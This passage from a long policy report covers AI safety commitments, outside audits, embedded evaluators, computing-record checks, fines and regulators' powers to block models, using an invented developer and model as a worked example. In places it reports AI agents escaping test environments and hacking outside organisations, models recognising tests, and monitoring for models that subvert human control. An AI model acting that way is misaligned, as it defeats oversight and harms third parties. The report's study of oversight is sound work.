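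On 3 December, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the fourth layer is weaker. Companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

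The six companies have very different amounts of work left. OpenAI has had a board committee with power over releases since 2024 and uses outside testers. Anthropic's own policy provides for third-party audits, and in September it promised to admit embedded evaluators. At Google DeepMind, the index's reviewers could not establish which internal body, if any, could halt a release without the executives' consent. They advised Meta to set up a process for auditing its safety framework. SpaceX probably has the most left to do, since the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, was not in the index, but it scored 50% on the 2023 commitments, including zero for protecting model weights.

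Hiring an auditor by 31 December is easy to verify, but no date has been set for the auditor to finish. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Avani Desai's company, Schellman, sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because a company could meet the deadline by hiring an undemanding auditor, as steamboat owners could under the law of 1838. The "minimum internal standards" are also a problem, because six companies could meet the January deadline with six different standards. However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish shared standards, and the planned Standards Authority could give Google, OpenAI and Anthropic a place to write them.

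Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to verify them. The Accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 commitments suited theirs, because most Accord signatories train frontier models. But it is still vague, and the audit reports go to the board, and nobody has to publish even a summary.

### What voluntary promises are good for

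The greatest advantage of these promises is speed. The idea for the Accord came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and six companies had signed within about a week. The Accord's vagueness helped, since companies can agree quickly on a text that sets no pass marks.

Voluntary promises also gave companies and governments a shared vocabulary. Many of the Seoul signatories have published policies with a similar outline, so a regulator can now ask a developer for its capability thresholds and expect a meaningful answer.

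Lawmakers then copied parts of these promises. The EU Code requires its signatories to have a safety framework, much like the one companies promised in Seoul. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and to follow it. The Act still allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

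Governments can also accept promises in place of laws. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment may give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A government that wants to avoid regulating has good reason to accept that illusion. David Sacks treated the Accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories agreed that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

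Despite the Accord, members of Congress had by early December put forward three proposals for a new regulator in the Commerce Department that would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One proposal was still a discussion draft, and none had become law.

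## How could outsiders check that a developer complies?

Outsiders can catch a careless developer if they can examine its unreleased models, its records and its staff, but no method in use in December 2026 would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive them. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting evaluators work inside their offices, where they get a much closer view than most earlier testers had. But both companies can restrict what the evaluators publish, and no law stops either company from ending the arrangement.

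### Published documents and public models

The easiest check is to read what a developer publishes. If Alder reports that its monitor caught 97% of hidden misbehaviour in Heron, a reader can confirm that the report came out on time and contains the required figures, but cannot tell whether Alder published the best of ten test runs or left out the agents in its research cluster.

Anyone can also test the version of Heron that Alder sells. This exposes a developer that carelessly released a broken safeguard. But public testers learn nothing about the models that Alder has not released, and Alder can change the public version the day after they finish.

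### Tests of unreleased models

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. The testers usually work remotely, sending tasks to the model and reading its answers. A dishonest developer could give them a different version from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a public chatbot ranking and released a different version for download. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but many readers of the ranking missed that.

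Remote tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Seeing the reasoning makes it easier to notice when a model identifies a task as a possible test. However, testers still rely on each developer to tell them which model is its most capable.

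Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Testing a model cannot reveal such procedures. Testing a finished model also could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

### Audits of records and staff

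An auditor who can read Alder's internal records can check what the company actually did. If a monitor flagged Heron in May and nobody opened the alert until July, the time stamps will show the delay. Interviews also help because staff know which records matter and which were never kept.

METR has done several reviews of this kind at Anthropic. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it read unredacted drafts and other internal material. It had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and a developer that wanted to game the review probably could have. The *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was more critical. In it, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as a result. OpenAI also let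 METR test its monitoring of its own agents in 2026, and METR found gaps.

These reviews seem good at finding weak arguments and overlooked faults. They are worse at finding what a company has deliberately left out, because the company chooses which documents to hand over and can hold awkward discussions by phone.

### What computing records can show

A developer might also secretly train a model. Computing records are the best way to check for this, because training a frontier model takes a large share of a company's chips for weeks.

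Suppose Alder owns 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a 90-day quarter they provide 216 million chip-hours. Heron needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 83 million chip-hours. The software that assigns chips to jobs also recorded 90 million for serving customers, 20 million for small experiments and 8 million when chips were idle or under repair. Together these account for 201 million, leaving 15 million unexplained. That is only 7% of the total, but enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

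Alder could edit its own records, so an auditor should compare them with electricity bills, chip purchases and invoices from cloud companies. Alder could also record the hidden training as customer service. Pretraining is fairly easy to tell apart from that, since thousands of chips exchange data in step for weeks, while customer demand rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of it generating answers, as it does for customers. The auditor could check whether the hours recorded for customers match the amount of text that customers paid for. (Mislabelling would be a problem for checks on research budgets too.)

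Computing records would not show computing rented in another company's name. Small jobs are also easy to miss. A thousandth of the computing used to train Heron, only 83,000 chip-hours, could be enough to train away its refusals. The records can therefore reveal a large undeclared model, but they cannot show whether Alder followed the rules when it trained a declared one.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

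"Audited" could mean anything from a week of remote tests to months inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched the non-profit AVERI alongside the paper to promote such audits. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

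- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors do some testing but rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can mostly speak only about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Auditors assess the company as a whole, including its security and internal use of AI.
- **AAL-3** takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and decisions.
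- **AAL-4** lets auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and recommend that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Developers could therefore satisfy the White House Accord's promise of an outside auditor by being audited at a level that leaves many opportunities for deception.

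They also want an audit to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. An audit in March might assume that Heron has no internet access, and would expire if Alder connected Heron to the internet in April. Somebody has to notice the change, which is one reason to keep evaluators inside the company.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei gave embedded evaluators three jobs: checking that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess how well its models and training processes are aligned.

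Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an independent evaluator. Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's newest models and test its safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and reports early talks with Hugging Face.

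According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR can publish its conclusions without giving Anthropic a veto, but Anthropic can remove confidential details. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a legitimate safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

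Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that no company uses Anthropic's coding tool more widely than Accenture. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet.

Anthropic entered these arrangements voluntarily, so it can also end them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, which would meet this objection if the law also protected them from removal.

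### OpenAI's narrower version

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September too. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
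- **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to give them extra access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its public report would not cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

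The limits on talking to staff may matter more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

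OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The assessors' access is still valuable, especially their access to training records. But in May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed warning signs that did not reach the company's leaders. An evaluator might have found those signs by reading internal messages, but could easily have missed them if limited to approved conversations.

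Google and Meta gave METR access to their models for its pilot in early 2026, but the pilot lasted only a month. The outside auditors they promised to hire under the Accord do not have to be embedded in the companies.

### Bank supervisors have more power

Amodei cites banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, has long stationed examiners at the largest national banks. By law they can inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. Banks pay fees to the regulator but cannot choose or remove their examiners. Embedded AI evaluators also work in the company's offices but have none of these powers. They can publish more, however, because bank examiners' findings are normally confidential.

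Even bank examiners sometimes fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

### Independence, secrecy and scarce expertise

Money is the most obvious threat to an auditor's independence, because a firm that wants a developer to hire it again has a reason to be lenient. Instead of choosing and paying their own auditors, developers could pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the auditors.

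Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR also receives model access and tokens from developers. Goodfire's case is more awkward because, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

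Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want an official body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. OpenAI's protocols already cover conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

Auditors who hold several developers' secrets also become targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May, through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from any leak, it shows a model's output only to the people working on that evaluation and gives unreleased models codenames (METR, 2026). Developers can also keep their most sensitive records on their own premises and let a few auditors read them there.

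Strict independence rules would worsen the shortage of auditors, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies or know people who do. When AVERI launched, Fortune (2026) identified finding enough qualified auditors as a problem. METR is now working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could cause it to miss the same problem at two leading developers. California's legislature passed two bills in 2026 that could help. As Lehane describes them, one would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and the other would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards.

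### Employees who report problems

Employees may know about problems that auditors don't think to ask about. If staff who handle serious safety risks report a catastrophic danger or a breach of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the Act forbids developers to punish them for it. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. EU whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

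The California Act does not list private evaluators such as METR among the people staff can safely report to. An employee who gives METR confidential information has to rely mostly on the employer's own rules for protection.

Developers need to keep secrets from being disclosed, even by well-meaning staff. But employees who can't tell which conversations with an evaluator could get them fired will probably say less. A common standard could specify what staff may tell an embedded evaluator without asking first, and lawmakers could give those conversations the same legal protection as a report to the attorney general.

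## What penalties could hold a developer to a standard?

A fine deters a company only if it costs more, on average, than breaking the rule brings in. The largest fine under California's AI safety law is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in summer 2026. European fines could reach about $2 billion for a company of that size, but the power to keep a model off the market is usually a stronger threat. The US government used that kind of power against two Anthropic models in June 2026, although it had published no rule that Anthropic could have followed to avoid the action.

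### When does a fine deter?

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule, and has a chance *p* of being caught and made to pay a fine *F*. The fine deters the company if

*p* × *F* > *G*

So if regulators catch one violation in four, the fine has to be more than four times the gain.

Fortune's report on Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing gives revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, or about $185 million a day. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, earns the same and expects a fifth of it, $37 million a day, to come from Heron. Heron's monitor has failed the common standard's test, and fixing it would delay the release by four weeks. If Alder releases Heron anyway, it makes about $1.04 billion in extra sales. Half of that goes on computing and other costs, leaving a gain of about $520 million. With a one in four chance of being caught, only a fine above roughly $2.1 billion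 would deter Alder.

California's maximum fine would cost Alder an average of $250,000, while its gain would be about 2,000 times that. The EU's AI Act sets a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Alder's rate of sales, 3% is about $2 billion, so a one in four chance of paying it would cost an average of $510 million. That would cancel almost all of the gain, but only if the regulator always imposed the maximum. If it usually imposed a third of the maximum, Alder would still come out about $350 million ahead.

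The European ceiling also lags behind a fast-growing company's revenue, because it is based on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Three per cent of a year's revenue at that rate is $168 million, less than the company took in on an average day a year later.

Companies have other reasons to obey the law. A violation can put off customers and recruits, and a company with public shareholders has to explain it to them. These costs could easily exceed $1 million, but most of them arise only if somebody finds out. Better detection therefore makes every kind of penalty more effective. If embedded evaluators raised Alder's chance of being caught from one in four to nine in ten, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $2.1 billion to about $580 million.

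### Keeping a model off the market

A power to withdraw models reduces what a developer gains by breaking the standard. Suppose a regulator discovers Heron's faulty monitor a week after release and orders Alder to stop selling the model until it has fixed the fault. Alder then gets one week of early profit (about $130 million) instead of four. It also angers its customers, some of whom will move to Birch. The regulator doesn't have to work out the right fine, because a withdrawal costs the developer more when the model sells more.

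But the regulator still has to discover the fault. A rule that requires approval before release largely avoids this problem, because Alder has to produce a passing test result before it can sell Heron. Alder could hide a bad monitor much more easily than it could hide selling an unapproved model to millions of people. It could still cheat on the test, so approval works best when somebody else runs the test.

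Control over release is much less useful against a developer that keeps its best model in-house. If Heron speeds up Alder's research, Alder might not mind a few months' ban on selling it. For such a model, a regulator would also need power over training and internal use.

### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model, restrict sales of the model in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also demand documents from the developer, test the model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. The maximum fine for refusing to hand over information or give access to the model is the same as for breaking the safety rules. No American agency has comparable powers under a law on AI.

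The Commission may soon make serious use of these powers for the first time. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models.

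The companies may have a defence in the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers tests like these, but it fits the Hugging Face incident only partly, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market.

The Commission also relies on developers to report their own incidents. The Act requires them to report serious ones, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of this duty is uncertain because it depends on a single definition. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Nor has it said whether it told the Commission about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Every incident that falls outside the definition lowers a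 developer's chance of being caught, however large the fine. The EU Code's fixed reporting deadlines help only once a company accepts that an incident meets the definition.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, but their fines are far smaller than the European ones. The third column of the table shows how long Anthropic took to earn the amount of each maximum fine in the third quarter of 2026.

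| Law | Maximum fine | Anthropic's earning time | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 8 minutes, then 23 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
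| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | about 11 days | August 2026 for fines |

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making certain false statements, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The last matters most because it makes a company's promise enforceable in court. But only the state Attorney General can sue. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to an official California Assembly analysis.

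A fine charged "per violation" could become large, depending on how a court counts violations. If Alder ran a faulty monitor for four weeks, a court might count one violation or 28, one for each day. Deterring Alder in the earlier example would take fines for more than 2,000 violations.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the allegation especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not commit to an investigation.

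New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In March 2026 the state cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The cut made little difference to deterrence, since even a one in four chance of the original $30 million fine has an expected cost of only $7.5 million. A more promising change, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules. The department can fill in details as models change, without waiting for legislators.

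Illinois went further on detection with a law signed in July 2026, the first in any state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits will make violations harder to hide. But the law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine at $3 million, including for repeat offenders, so Alder would profit from an early release even if it were certain to be caught.

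These laws at least push developers towards one set of rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere. Congress could undo this. The Great American AI Act, a bill released on 4 June, would require audits of the leading developers twice a year but freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

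### How the US government withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

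Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking skills, and had safeguards to keep people from using those skills. Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. It added that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release. It argued that nobody could release a new model if every developer had to meet the standard applied to Fable 5.

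Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the government never published its evidence. But the department's legal argument was weak in any case. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to apply this rule to a chatbot, because users see its answers but not its weights or code. Regulators had already classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

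Commerce could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on many of the original's answers. However, under the rules, giving a foreigner a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work out the code from the program. The letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered people from every country.

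The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, in The Next Web, reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the ban was hard to sustain while customers could get similar capabilities elsewhere.

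The withdrawal was a far stronger penalty than any state fine. Eighteen days without Heron would cost Alder about $670 million in sales, as much as 670 maximum fines under SB 53. The withdrawal also took effect within hours.

### Licensing without published rules

At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. In early August, officials briefed the leading companies on an unpublished "voluntary framework" under which developers can submit a model for review up to 30 days before release. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the terms "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk", which determine whether a model is covered, had no clear definition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026).

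President Trump's June executive order on AI said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. The legal forum Just Security points out that it could not have done so without a basis in existing law. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration created such a system in practice, because no developer can safely refuse a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes Trump on most issues, but critics on the right agree with it on this one. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

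Secrecy makes abuse easier. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of AI, so outsiders could not tell whether it had acted on safety grounds or out of spite. The Center for American Progress adds that officials could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or quietly give one political party early access to a new model before an election. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

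Secret rules also weaken deterrence. The earlier formula applies only if a company can avoid the penalty by behaving well. If Alder has a 25% chance of losing Heron when it breaks the rules and a 20% chance when it follows them, only the 5-point difference gives it a reason to comply. Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards and lost its models anyway. Developers learned from the episode to keep officials happy, which may make them more careful, but they did not learn which safeguards to build.

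### Proposals for a lawful power to block models

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, it had published a framework for this power alongside Amodei's essay on AI policy. Under the framework, fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each repeat violation, which would fix the main fault in the state laws. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

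The framework would also have evaluators rated and assigned to developers, to stop companies from picking the most lenient one, according to The Decoder. Federal law would override state law only if it was at least as strict.

Anthropic then circulated a bill in Congress that safety advocates called weaker than the main bill already there. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, a provision that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

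The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe is the more serious weakness. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because its maker had not shown that it was safe. Under a rule like the one in the draft, she would have had to convince a judge that the drug was about to cause a disaster. Heron's 91% monitor would almost certainly be allowed under such a rule. But a court hearing would have protected Anthropic in June, when officials acted on evidence they never published. A law could get most of both benefits by making the developer prove that it meets a published standard and letting it appeal quickly to a court if the regulator refuses.

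Some proposals would not let the evaluator block a release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises a plan that would require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but let developers release their models whatever the result. Developers could also go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, as drug companies could before 1962. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors.

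The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told reporters that the work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The Center for American Progress sees this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at what is needed. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes have to restrict a dangerous model quickly, but wants the restriction to be temporary, public and open to challenge in court, possibly with a vote in Congress to overturn it.

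California's approach is different. SB 813 covers the designation of independent assessors, and AB 1405 covers the registration of AI auditors. Both bills were on their way to Governor Newsom when Lehane endorsed them on 9 September. He prefers federal rules on assessors but thinks California's could serve until Congress acts. Better auditors would raise the chance of catching a violation, but the two bills alone would do little about the consequences for the developer, so they need to be paired with a stronger penalty.

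Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises them:

1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or licensed private testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
3. Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
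4. Developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Models above set capability thresholds could not be trained or released without matching gains in safety.

The second principle goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, which concentrated on deployment. It would give regulators power over models like the one that attacked Hugging Face and, unlike the October draft, it would require evaluators to have a licence. Stopping a training run is also a severe penalty for a company in a race. However, the harm from wrongly stopping one is hard to see, so the same protections against secrecy and favouritism would have to apply.

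### Lawsuits, insurance and government contracts

Courts can already make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. One advantage over regulation is that nobody has to foresee exactly what will go wrong. The amount a company pays also rises with the damage, but only up to what it owns.

Suppose Alder has $50 billion that a court could take, and Heron has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, which is in the range Amodei fears from a swarm of agents. The expected damage is $5 billion, but Alder can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would refuse to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely, even though the safeguard would be worth five times its cost. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Victims may also struggle to prove which company's model harmed them, and a large enough disaster could leave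 no working courts.

Punishing executives personally would partly get around this limit. American chief executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison, and Congress could apply the same rule to safety reports. This rule would work better against lies than against honest mistakes, since prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew the report was false.

Compulsory insurance gives an insurer a financial stake in a developer's safety before an accident happens. Boiler insurers inspected boilers, and nuclear plants could hardly operate without cover. But insurers use past claims to set prices, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. They also count on most customers not having accidents at the same time, whereas a single AI system could damage thousands of insured businesses in a day. An insurer would therefore probably cap its cover far below $500 billion,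 and would have no financial reason to worry about losses above the cap.

Developers could pool their risk, as owners of American nuclear reactors do. If five developers each had to pay up to $20 billion after an accident at any of them, the pool would provide up to $100 billion. That would cover only a fifth of the damage in the example, but each company would have a strong reason to want its rivals inspected.

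Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that fail an audit, and could do this quickly by writing the condition into their contracts. But a developer would lose at most the business of the government and its contractors, which is much less than the damage from a catastrophe. A government that depends on one company's model for defence may also hesitate to give it up.

The Pentagon has already shown how government purchasing power can work against safety. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology, as the Al Habtoor Research Centre recounts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two federal courts. Unless purchasing rules specify which safety failures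 will lose a developer its contracts, officials can use those rules to punish a company for having safeguards they dislike.

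## How much research effort goes to safety, and what would more of it buy?

Safety gets a small share of AI research on every available measure. It accounted for about 2% of AI articles up to 2023, roughly 8% of papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, and 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for research in one week of July 2026. More safety research would probably reduce the danger from advanced AI, but doubling it would not halve the danger. How much it would help depends largely on whether lessons from today's models still apply to stronger ones.

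### Why the share is hard to count

Suppose Alder trains Heron to follow instructions more closely. Heron becomes less likely to delete files its user wanted to keep, but it also becomes more useful, so customers will pay more for it. Alder could reasonably call this either safety or capability research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, had to write its own definition of AI safety research because the field has no widely accepted one.

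The definition of safety research can change the reported share severalfold. If 80% of Alder's research serves only capability, 5% serves only safety and 15% serves both, Alder can truthfully report a safety share of 5% or 20%. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so Alder's safety share would be 5%. Their rule suits a limit on capability research, because a developer can't avoid the limit by renaming a project. However, it understates the effort that goes into safety, and a developer under such a limit would have less reason to do work that helps with both.

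### The safetywashing test

Definitions of safety research rely on judgement, so Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used a statistical test to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything other than general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety progress.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model. The weights were the ones that best captured how the models differed. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, and there are *n* models with no ties, the correlation is

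ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

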